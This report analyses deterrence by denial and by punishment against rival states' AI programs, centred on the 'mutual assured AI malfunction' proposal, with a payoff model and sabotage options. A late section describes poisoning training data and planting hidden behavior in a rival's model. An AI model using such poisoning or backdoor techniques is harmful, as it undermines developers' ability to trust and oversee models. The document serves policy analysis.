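# Deterrence by Denial and Deterrence by Punishment against AI Development Programs

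## The two kinds of threat and the AI program they are aimed at

Deterrence means trying to keep another party from doing something by convincing it that the losses or risks would outweigh the gains. A state that fears a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program can try this in two ways. Under deterrence by denial, it threatens the program itself by preparing to ruin training runs, disable data centers or cut off the supply of chips, so that the rival expects the effort to fail. Under deterrence by punishment, it threatens harm elsewhere, through sanctions or attacks on unrelated assets, so that the rival expects to end up worse off even if the program succeeds.

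Both terms date from the Cold War. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, made them part of a general theory of how a country should divide its effort between discouraging an attack and preparing to defeat one. The terms entered the debate over AI after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed that great powers restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They mean projects aimed at superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

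### Deterrence, compellence and red lines

The threatener is the state that makes the deterrent threat, and the target is the state whose AI program the threatener wants to restrain. The United States and China could each be both at once, and the 2025 proposal assumes they would be.

Snyder, quoted in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, says that deterrence works on an enemy's "intentions", while defense reduces the enemy's "capability" to do damage. A lock defends a house even if a burglar doesn't know about it, but it deters him only if he does. Sabotage can also work without deterring anyone. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a strong enough country may not need to bargain, because it can "disarm and disable" its opponent. A state that corrupts a rival's training run without the rival ever finding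 out has used this kind of force and has not deterred the rival. Deterrence requires the rival to know of the danger beforehand and hold back because of it, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge.

A threat can also aim to make an adversary act, or stop something it has already begun. Schelling called this compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and distinguished it from deterrence by timing and initiative. The deterring side can set a tripwire and wait, leaving the next move to the adversary. The compelling side has to act first and often has to keep up the pressure until the adversary gives way, so it needs a form of pressure it can bear for that long. In the North Korean example in *credible commitments*, keeping the country from pursuing a nuclear program would be deterrence,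 and getting it to abandon one would be compellence. *Credible commitments* adds that, in practice, deterrence works best with a threat and compellence with a promise.

The leading powers already train large models, so a threat against an AI program can be either deterrence or compellence. It is deterrence if the threatener demands that the target not begin some further step, and compellence if the threatener demands that it shut down a training run in progress, even if the threatened sabotage is the same.

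A red line is the act or threshold that will trigger the response. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that favors halting the development of advanced AI, a red line works only if the target cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing it, and the threatener can communicate it clearly and see when the target crosses it. MIRI's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States practices "strategic ambiguity" about its response, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which nobody could overlook.

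Red lines around gradual activities erode more easily. Schelling describes a child told to stay out of the water who sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades about, without ever plainly breaking the rule. He calls this salami tactics. MIRI expects the same trouble with AI, because models' help to AI researchers grows smoothly and no single increase looks like the moment to respond.

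Even a clear line deters only if the threat behind it is credible, meaning the target believes that the threatener can carry it out and would choose to. MIRI treats these as separate conditions, capability and will, and defines will as the resolve to act despite the response's consequences for the threatener itself. The target also has to believe the promise that it will escape the harm if it complies, which strategists call assurance. If it expects sabotage whatever it does, it gains nothing by holding back.

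### Snyder's distinction

Snyder first set out the two kinds of deterrence in *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, a Princeton research monograph of January 1959, and restated them in a 1960 article and his 1961 book. In the 1960 article, he described denial as "the capability to deny the other party any gains from the move" that one wants to deter (quoted in Rushby 2025, *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, an annotated bibliography for the Australian navy). He wrote in the same article that denial relies on military forces that can block an enemy's forces from taking territory. For Snyder, punishment relied on the threat of retaliation, mainly with nuclear weapons.

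The West used both kinds of threat in Cold War Europe. Its tanks and infantry near the border between the two Germanys threatened to defeat a Soviet invasion, which is denial. American nuclear forces threatened to devastate the Soviet Union itself however far its army got, which is punishment. NATO's ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet side's, as Yamashita recounts, so the alliance relied heavily on the nuclear threat and worried a good deal about whether Moscow believed it. Neither method requires these weapons; MIRI cites arming an ally as a classic case of denial, and economic sanctions in response to military aggression as a case of punishment.

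Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, write that a threatener can either inflict losses far greater than anything the aggressor could hope to gain or frustrate the attack. The two kinds of threat can therefore be told apart by what happens if the target goes ahead and the threatener does exactly what it threatened. The threat was denial if the target ends up without what it wanted, and punishment if the target has what it wanted but has lost something else.

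The test often fails to separate the two kinds of threat cleanly. An army that holds its ground denies the attacker its objective, but it also punishes the attacker by killing its soldiers. Nuclear strikes on an aggressor's homeland are a punishment that may also cut off the supplies its invading army needs. Snyder conceded this in the 1959 monograph, in a line Yamashita quotes: "An absolutely sharp distinction between the punishment and denial functions cannot be made". He kept the distinction because the two functions differ in how likely the threatener is to act and in how much damage the target must expect.

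### What an AI program is made of

An AI development program is everything a state or its companies use to build more capable AI. Its central activity is the training run, in which thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), work together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

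Part of the program is physical. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings that need cooling systems and a great deal of electricity, sometimes from a nearby power plant. The program also depends on the factories that make the chips, and Taiwan is central to that production. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age, because both are physical inputs that give leverage over other people's programs.

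The rest is information: weights, training data, code, algorithms and the know-how of the staff. Nearly all of this can exist in many places. A target that loses a data center must buy or manufacture new chips, but it loses nothing when one set of weights is deleted if another copy survives elsewhere. Tampering with a training run in progress has an intermediate effect. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version saved before the interference, so the attacker may destroy only the work done since that save.

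People fit neither category well. Researchers can carry what they know to a new site, but a program that loses them cannot restore them from a copy. People can also give attackers access to the program. Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders, some of them under extortion, who could alter weights or training data.

The mixture complicates any attempt to stop a program by force. Information that survives an attack shortens reconstitution, the rebuilding of the program afterwards, but it is of little use without hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a nation's power will come to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Defenders can also use hardening, which is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, such as burying facilities, keeping spare capacity or improving computer security. A program also need not be confined to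 one building or one government agency. Private firms drive much of AI development, and MIRI notes that the hardware may come from different makers and be run by different operators, with no single point at which an attacker could disable it all.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

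Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state watching a rival race toward superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, the watching state may perish along with everyone else. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance by finding a way to locate hidden nuclear submarines or shoot down every incoming missile. In their view, the watching state can accept neither outcome, so it will disable the project before completion. They argue that it can do this because sabotage is relatively easy and data centers are very hard to protect. Any state considering a bid for monopoly should therefore expect the bid to fail. They think this already describes how the AI powers stand toward one another, and much of their advice is about keeping the situation stable.

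The threat is aimed only at destabilizing AI projects, which the paper wants states to distinguish from data centers that merely serve consumers. It treats the standoff as temporary and as a reason for each side to accept inspections. The paper draws no precise red line, but Hendrycks later gave the example, quoted by MIRI, of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, a process the proposal calls an "intelligence recursion".

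The proposal sets out the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a list of increasingly severe hostile acts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals should know the rungs in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The rungs and examples below are theirs; the last column applies Snyder's distinction to them.

| Rung | What the threatener does | Kind of act |
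|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads AI developers' internal messages; penetrates staff devices and facilities | Information-gathering |
| Covert sabotage | Degrades training runs unnoticed; makes GPUs fail more often; steals model weights | Denial, except for the theft of weights |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables data centers or the power plants that feed them; deletes code | Denial |
| Strikes on data centers | Physically attacks data centers or their power plants | Denial |
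| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers on a large scale; threatens assets unrelated to AI | Punishment, with some denial mixed in |

Espionage does not set the program back, but a threatener needs it to know what to hit and when. Weight theft fits its rung poorly because it leaves the original weights in place, so the target's work continues at the same speed and the thief's own program may get faster. The theft does end the target's sole possession of the weights, which matters if the threatener fears a monopoly. But a threatener who fears that somebody will lose control of a superintelligence is worse off, because a second party now has the weights.

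MIRI observes that the ladder passes from denial to punishment at its top rung, broader hostilities. On the rungs of sabotage, cyberattack and physical strike, the threatener breaks things the program needs, and the damage itself is meant to make the project fail. Blockading a port does nothing to a training run in progress, and can influence the target only if its leaders value the port's trade more than the AI they hope to build. The top rung is not purely punitive, because it also includes large attacks on many data centers. Such attacks extend denial if they hit the sites where a dispersed program could resume. To the extent that they take down ordinary commercial services in the same buildings, they also do harm outside the program.

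More of MAIM's ladder is denial than its MAD-like name suggests. Mutual assured destruction is almost pure punishment, because retaliation destroys the attacker's society and does nothing to save the victim's. Three of MAIM's five rungs, by contrast, threaten only to make a particular project fail. MIRI's main disagreement with the proposal is over whether that threat is enough. It expects sabotage to delay a program rather than stop it, and concludes that MAIM would have to rely on its top rung.

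### Denial by defense and denial by attack

In Snyder's account of Europe, the side that practiced denial stayed on its own or its allies' ground. Michael Mazarr, an American defense analyst quoted by Rushby, writes that the "capability to deny amounts to a capability to defend". The defender's minefields and infantry hurt only an army that invades.

To sabotage an AI program, the threatener has to reach chips on the target's territory or weights on its networks. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across the road can block another car without doing anything further, and the other driver must decide whether to collide. The defender is the parked driver in classical denial, but in the AI case the target is parked and the threatener must decide whether to collide. The common claim that denial is the more stable kind of deterrence grew largely out of cases of defense, so it may not apply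 to sabotage.

Snyder's wording only partly covers sabotage. Wrecking a training run denies the target its gains from the move, but it does not block an army from taking territory. Later writers use the term "denial" more broadly. Erica Borghard, Benjamin Jensen and Mark Montgomery, in work that Rushby summarizes, apply it both to strengthening one's own defenses and to targeting an adversary's military capabilities rather than its population or economy. Data centers are hard to classify even under this broader usage, because a single facility may be both a commercial asset and the site of a feared military capability.

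A threatener can deny without attacking. It can refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment, which keeps inputs from the program without touching anything the target already owns. It can also try to make the finished AI less useful against it, for example by making its own nuclear forces harder to find and destroy. This last option most resembles Snyder's infantry, because the threatener only strengthens itself. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would be enough. They think superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation and might produce weapons that no one could prepare for because no one could foresee them.

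An AI program is also a different type of act from an invasion. An invasion crosses a border at a time everyone can date, and it takes something from a victim. An AI program is the acquisition of a capability, which the target builds at home over years with equipment that also serves paying customers. The threatener objects to what the target might later do with that capability. Using force against it when the rival is not about to attack is a preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues place the temptation to act against AI programs in that tradition. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It is also harder to see that an acquisition has failed than that an invasion has, because a target that loses a data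 center can order more chips.

The same strike can be denial or punishment, depending on which act the threatener wants to prevent. Suppose a state threatens to destroy its rival's largest data center. The threat is denial if it is meant to deter the rival from starting automated AI research there, and punishment if it is meant to deter an invasion of Taiwan, since losing the data center would not stop the invasion unless the invasion depended on software running there. The same distinction applies to a chip embargo imposed in response to an AI project or a war. Some strikes do both. Bombing a power plant that supplies a data center and the city next to it denies the program electricity and punishes the residents, whichever effect the attacker intended.

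## When each threat changes the target's choice and when it would be carried out

A threat against an AI program involves two decisions. The target decides whether to go ahead, given what it might lose. If it goes ahead, the threatener decides whether to act, given what it would lose by acting. A threat severe enough to stop the target may not be believed, because carrying it out would hurt the threatener too much. An attack may also be well worth carrying out but too weak to deter the target.

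A little algebra makes both decisions easier to follow. The model below is this report's own illustration. Its numbers are made up and have no unit, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| V | What success is worth to the target | 100 |
| C | What the target spends before any attack | 5 |
| r | Chance that the threatener carries out its threat | 0.8 |
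| q | Chance that an attack, once launched, defeats the program | 0.6 |
| P | Cost that the threatener imposes outside the program | varies |
| L | What the target loses if a rival succeeds instead | 0 at first |
| D | Harm that the threatener fears from the target's success | 100 |
| K | Cost to the threatener of acting, retaliation included | varies |

### The target's choice

Suppose the target gets zero if it complies. If it goes ahead, it spends C for certain. It then loses the program with probability rq, because the threatener has to act and the attack has to work. It also suffers P whenever the threatener acts, even if the program survives. The target therefore goes ahead when

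(1 − rq)V − C − rP > 0

Under pure punishment the threatener leaves the program alone, so q is zero and the target holds back only if rP is at least V − C, or 95 in the example. If r is 0.8, P must be at least 118.75, which is more than success is worth. A very large P can make up for a very small r. If P were 10,000, an r of just under 1% would be enough. Nuclear threats work in roughly this way even when people doubt they would be carried out.

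Under pure denial, P is zero, and the target holds back only if rq is at least 1 − C/V, which is 0.95. The threatener can't compensate for a weak r or q, since neither can exceed 1. If the target sees an 80% chance that the threatener will act, it will proceed even if the attack would never fail, because it still has a 20% chance of winning 100 for a stake of 5. If r and q are equal, each must be at least about 0.975.

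The threshold is that high because C is small relative to V. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, writes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that denial still depends on the unwanted act "not being cheap", since otherwise even a tiny chance of success is worth taking. He was writing about states that might attack AI programs, but the same reasoning applies to states that might build them. If the target had to spend 50 before it could succeed, an rq of 0.5 would deter it.

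A less valuable prize also lowers the rq needed to deter the target. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the first country to reach superintelligence might not dominate the others, because its rivals may be only months behind or may steal its model. An rq of 0.5 can also deter a project that is worth 10 to the target and costs 5. Denial thus works best against expensive projects of modest value. A bid for superintelligence may cost many billions of dollars, but if the target's leaders expect it to bring global dominance, C/V is still close to zero.

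Most real threats would mix the two kinds. With r = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the target keeps a 52% chance of success, so going ahead is worth 52 − 5 = 47 before any punishment. To deter the target, 0.8P must be at least 47, so P must be at least 58.75. The chance of sabotage cuts the necessary punishment roughly in half.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) derives a simpler condition of the same kind for a coalition whose voting rules determine whether it responds to an attack. The aggressor attacks if the chance of a response is below its benefit divided by the sum of that benefit and its loss from retaliation. This is the model above with no sunk cost and a response that always wipes out the gain. If the benefit and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of a response is enough to deter the aggressor. This is much lower than 0.95 because a failed attack now also brings a loss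 from retaliation.

In all of these conditions, r is the target's belief, and several things can lower it. The threatener has to notice that the target has crossed the line, have an attack ready, and have leaders willing to order it. If each is 90% likely and independent of the others, r is only 0.73. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says governments may be too slow to develop the means of sabotage. The target's belief can also be wrong. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might mistake a serious threat for a bluff, go ahead, and be attacked.

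### Rivals, delays and second attempts

Compliance is worth less than zero if somebody else is racing too. Suppose the target loses L when a rival succeeds, and that it suffers this loss both if it stays out and if an attack defeats its program. Only success avoids it. Going ahead then beats staying out when

(1 − rq)(V + L) − C − rP > 0

so L simply adds to V. If L is 100, denial alone needs an rq of 0.975, and the mixed threat needs a P of 123.75 instead of 58.75. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel much the same.

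If the threatener is also the rival, it controls much of L. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while continuing to develop its own, and to be more open to a settlement if China offers to slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts reciprocal slowdown among the advantages of mutual deterrence. A threatener that won't restrain its own program needs a much larger threat to get the same result.

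The model assumes that the target decides by the average outcome, but leaders may refuse a gamble that looks favorable on average. MIRI thinks the near-certain loss of a massive investment, or the prospect of escalation, could deter a cautious government. If so, the necessary rq would fall below 0.95. MIRI also lists pressures to proceed, including ambition, fear and domestic politics. I would add that a large L makes staying out dangerous, in which case caution no longer favors it.

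An attack that only delays the program destroys a fraction d of V. Sabotage then reduces the target's expected payoff by rqdV, and denial alone works only if rqd reaches 0.95. Suppose a year's delay destroys a tenth of the value. Even if the attack is certain to happen and to cause that delay, the target still nets 90 − 5 = 85. With r = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the threatener needs a P of 112.75, only slightly less than it would need without sabotage.

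The harm a delay does to the target, and so its value as a deterrent, depends on how close rivals are as well as on how long the delay lasts. If the target leads by six months and loses a year, its rival finishes first, and the target may lose all of V and suffer L as well. If nobody else is close, or if both sides lose a year, the delay changes the date of success but not the winner. The next section covers how long a delay an attack could cause.

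A target that fails can try again, which is why *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of whether repeated sabotage is viable. With a 52% chance of success each time, the target needs just under two attempts on average. It spends a little less than 10 and ends up with about 90, ignoring lost time. The option to retry doesn't change the point at which the target gives up if each attempt has the same cost, payoff and odds. But if staff and algorithms survive and rebuilding costs only 2, the threatener has to defeat 98% of further attempts to discourage them.

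### The objection that halting costs as much as sabotage

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a bid for superintelligence. They argued that halting, which also leaves the state without its program, would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

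The model's results agree with them almost exactly. Suppose the target is certain that an attack will come and will succeed. It ends up with −C if it goes ahead and zero if it complies, so compliance saves it only C, which is 5. Adding L changes nothing, because the target suffers that loss in both cases. If the attack might fail, the target gives up 5 for a chance at 100.

Denial has even less leverage over a program already under way. A target that has spent 4 of the program's cost of 5 can save only 1 by halting, so denial now needs an rq of 0.99. The leading powers have been building data centers and training large models for years, so they may have already spent much of C.

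Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. They expect it to deter the racer from using the riskiest methods, particularly an "intelligence recursion" of fully automated AI research. They also expect the racer to spend heavily on hardening, which leaves less for research. And if it hardens its program and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn how hostile its intentions are. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect a state to persist at all costs against such a response.

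This reply is strongest when the threat steers the target to a different route instead of stopping it. Suppose the target has a slower, more closely supervised route worth 60, also at a cost of 5, and the threatener leaves that route alone. The target prefers it to the recursion once (1 − rq) × 100 is no more than 60, so an rq of 0.4 is enough. The threat in the running example has an rq of 0.48, which is far too low to stop the target from building advanced AI but enough to change how the target builds it. The RAND objection doesn't apply here, because the target gives up only the difference in value between the two routes.

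This works only if the threatener can tell the routes apart from outside and the target believes that the slower route is safe from attack. More supervision reduces the danger that somebody loses control of a superintelligence, but a threatener that fears a rival's monopoly has only postponed the problem.

Making the target spend money on hardening is less clearly a gain for the threatener. In the example, the target would pay up to 24 for hardening that cut q from 0.6 to 0.3. If the work cost only 10, the target would be 10 poorer, but its chance of success would rise from 52% to 76%. The threatener would have made the program more expensive but also harder to stop. The expense slows the target only if it was already short of money or engineers.

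Hardening is also weak evidence of hostile intent, because a company has ordinary reasons to protect a data center from thieves and criminal hackers. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, observes that most measures to protect an AI industry give its owner little offensive military power, so a rival has less reason to see them as preparation for aggression.

The objection has another gap, which Hendrycks and Khoja could have pressed harder. It assumes that the target loses the same thing whether it halts or is attacked, but a data center may run commercial services alongside the feared project. The target keeps those services if it halts the project and loses them only if an attack destroys the building, so a strike intended purely as denial would also punish the target. Suppose the services are worth 20. Their loss enters the model exactly as P does, so the threatener needs only 38.75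 of additional punishment instead of 58.75.

The extra leverage from threatening harmless AI services depends on what the threatener demands. If it wants the target to give up all advanced AI, the target would lose those services even if it complied, so threatening them adds no leverage. Destroying them also gives the target more reason to retaliate. Delaney suggests that people who favor a MAIM arrangement should want data centers in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to lead to war. That would make an attack less risky for the threatener and less frightening to the target.

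### Why a threatener would carry out an attack that denies

Once the target has gone ahead, the threatener faces a harm of D if the program succeeds. An attack removes that harm with probability q and costs K, so it pays for itself when

qD > K

With D = 100 and q = 0.6, the threatener gains by attacking as long as K is below 60. It would have the same reason to attack even if it had never made a threat, which is the main reason denial is credible. The target doesn't have to believe that the threatener will keep its word, only that it will act in its own interests. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the target doesn't even need to know who did the damage, because the prospect of losing the project can discourage it whoever is responsible.

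But K can be very large. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the threatener would lose 10 directly by attacking and would also face a 5% chance of a war in which it would lose 1,000. K is then 60, and the threatener no longer has an incentive to attack. The target can therefore deter an attack by making its own retaliation more likely.

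Doubts about whether an attack would work give the target more hope of keeping its program and make the threatener less willing to attack. If K is 50 and q falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the attack is no longer worthwhile for the threatener. The target's risk of losing the program then falls from 48% to nearly zero, because it no longer expects an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat fails at this point because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

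A covert attack can have a low K, because a target that doesn't know whom to blame has trouble retaliating. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. A covert operation with a 10% chance of success and a K of 5 is still worth attempting when D is 100, but it would do almost nothing to deter a target that expected it.

The threatener's condition is much easier to meet than the target's. With K at 20, the threatener gains from attacking whenever q is above 0.2, while denial alone deters the target only if rq reaches 0.95. In the wide range between these thresholds, the threatener attacks and the target carries on. MIRI reports a similar pattern in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. The essay reports that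 cyberattacks, and even physical strikes, had not yet halted AI development in any game its author had seen. A few games are weak evidence, and players may accept losses that a real government would not.

Delaney gives rough probabilities for the real case, in which the United States leads and China threatens. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. The chance of both is therefore 42%. This is based on one analyst's guesses and covers only a delay, but it is still far below the near-certainty of defeat that denial alone requires. Delaney also estimates a 60% chance that the United States then backs down, which makes the probability of the whole sequence about 25%.

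Because the threatener has its own interest in attacking, the target can easily believe the threat but has more trouble believing a promise not to attack if it complies. A threatener that can't see whether the target has complied may attack anyway, to be safe. Suppose the target expects a 30% chance of suffering P even if it holds back. Going ahead then raises the risk by only 50 percentage points, to 80%, and the P needed to deter it rises from 58.75 to 94.

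The target can also try to reduce D by convincing the threatener that it would not abuse its success. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signaling game, in which one state tries to show that it would respect the other's sovereignty, and the other decides whether to attack before the first gains a decisive advantage. One kind of signal is "tying hands", which means making a promise costly to break. Delaney suggests that the United States could add a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments to the rules governing its AI models. He doubts that much of what a state does beforehand could bind it once it had a decisive advantage.

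### Why punishment is harder to believe

The threatener has no such built-in motive to punish after the fact. The target has already gone ahead, and harm done elsewhere does not itself stop the program. The threatener loses K by punishing and gains nothing unless the harm forces the target to halt or the threatener needs to protect its reputation.

If punishment has a probability h of forcing a halt, it is worth carrying out when hD exceeds K. With K = 30 and D = 100, h must be above 30%. Punishing to force a halt is compellence rather than deterrence. Reputation matters only if there will be later disputes in which somebody remembers how the government acted. Punishing a minor violation may make a government's next threat more believable, but a reputation for toughness is worth little if the government expects its rival's success to settle every future dispute.

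Some punishments harm the threatener so little that this hardly matters. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that carrying out a retaliatory threat is sometimes in the threatener's own interest. One example would be an import ban that its manufacturers had wanted for years. But a punishment that is painless to impose may not hurt the target enough to offset V.

When carrying out a threat would leave the threatener worse off, Schelling's answer in *The Art of Commitment* was to give up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows that it can't retreat. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city against a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. In the model, a commitment adds a penalty for failing to act. If K is 30 and punishment has a 10% chance of averting a harm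 of 100, the penalty must be more than 20 for the threatener to prefer following through.

Mueller lists some ways to create such a penalty, including explicit red lines and public statements that would hurt leaders politically if they abandoned them. The most extreme is an automatic response with no human decision, like the doomsday machine that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined. Leaders generally dislike binding themselves this way, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. The target can also learn from a precise red line how far it can safely go.

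Schelling had another solution for punishments so terrible that no leader would choose to carry them out. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recounts his image of two adversaries with matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because both would burn, but either can make an accident more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It combines a small r with an enormous P, but the threatener runs the same risk as the target. If each side would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the 0.95% chance that deters the target also gives the threatener an expected loss of 95. With D at 100, running that risk would barely be worthwhile even if doing so were sure to prevent the rival's success.

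### Why punishment has to come before success

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike needs a larger prize to justify it when retaliation would do more damage or when the strike is less likely to disarm the enemy. In its model of the AGI race, a leader that keeps control of its AI dominates the follower in every domain, so the follower has no credible second strike.

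If that is right, punishment planned for after the program succeeds would not deter the target, because it would count on using its new capability to block missiles, disable the threatener's networks or make itself independent of the trade that sanctions cut off. The term rP then drops out of the target's payoff from success. If the threatener also can't sabotage the program, no P would be large enough to deter the target. Mazarr sees the same problem with strikes on the program itself, since a side that reaches superintelligence before it is hit can prevent the attack, which gives it "a veto power" over the whole strategy.

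The threatener therefore has to punish early enough that the target feels the harm before its program succeeds. Suppose sanctions take two years to hurt and the target is eighteen months from finishing. Sanctions imposed now can affect its decision only if its leaders care about losses they expect to be able to reverse. Imposing sanctions earlier means acting on weaker evidence about what the target is building, and possibly punishing a project that would never have succeeded.

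James Fearon, an American political scientist, disputes the premise in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI will not end countries' vulnerability to nuclear attack, so a state with well-protected nuclear forces could still answer coercion with nuclear risk. Delaney similarly argues that a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even a mostly successful disarming strike might leave dozens of warheads. If they are right, punishment can come later, and success is worth less to the target and is less dangerous to the threatener, so V and D both fall. Halving V to 50 in the running example cuts the necessary P from 58.75 to 26.25. But the target's leaders act on what they expect AI to do for them, and if they wrongly believe that success will make them invulnerable, they will still discount later retaliation.

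## What it takes to stop an AI program by attacking it or its inputs

How long an attack delays an AI program depends on how quickly the target can replace what it lost. Since the target can restore weights and code from copies, an attacker who wants to delay the program by years has to destroy the target's installed hardware or cut off the hardware it planned to buy.

### Interfering with training

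Developers can return to a version saved before the interference, so corrupting a training run delays them by little more than the time they take to notice it. If they notice after three weeks, they lose those three weeks plus the time they need to find the fault.

Contaminated training data can set a developer back further, because every saved version of the model may already reflect it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports research finding that the number of deliberately corrupted samples needed to spoil a large language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is, so a developer can't rely on volume to dilute them. Once developers discover the problem, they have to find the bad data and may have to retrain the model from the beginning, but they still have the chips to do it.

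Delaney describes a subtler kind of damage, in which an attacker plants hidden behavior in a model or merely claims to have done so. The target might then hesitate to use the model for sensitive military work, and so lose much of the advantage it wanted. It could recover by auditing the model or training a clean one, but until then it couldn't be sure whether the claim was a bluff. This method suits only a threatener that fears a rival's dominance, because one that fears a superintelligence that nobody controls has no reason to make it less predictable.

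### Damaging hardware and cutting off power

Malicious software can also make machines damage themselves, as the Stuxnet worm did with Iranian uranium centrifuges. A similar attack on AI hardware would force the target to replace the damaged chips. MIRI doubts that such an attack could reach most of a country's varied AI hardware, because operators who saw machines failing could switch off the power to the rest.

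Replacement chips may be slow to arrive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), an American think tank, reports that chip production now limits the growth of AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A company that lost its chips would have to outbid other buyers or wait. Its government could give its orders priority, but other buyers would then get fewer chips.

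Cutting off power or cooling leaves most of the chips intact but idle. The target recovers when it repairs the equipment or finds another supply, but a large enough supply is hard to find. Help Net Security cites estimates that Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, draws 751 megawatts. Moving the chips is also difficult because the densest racks need liquid cooling, and older data centers can't run them without being rebuilt.

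Developers care a great deal about this kind of delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, estimates that starting up a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt commercial data center in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence would worry more about the lost year than the money.

Raising energy prices does much less to stop an AI program. The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, nevertheless judged in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that chip factories and finished data centers would keep running. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC spent under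 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its production. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and can earn over $15,000 in rent. The analysis is tentative, and its author claims no expertise in energy, but electricity costs are small relative to revenue in both cases. A blockade that raises fuel prices would hurt many other businesses before it stopped an AI program.

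At the extreme, Delaney considers nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. Their electromagnetic pulse could ruin power grids and electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. Such a nuclear attack would deny the target its AI program, but it would also harm everyone who depends on electricity.

### Strikes on data centers

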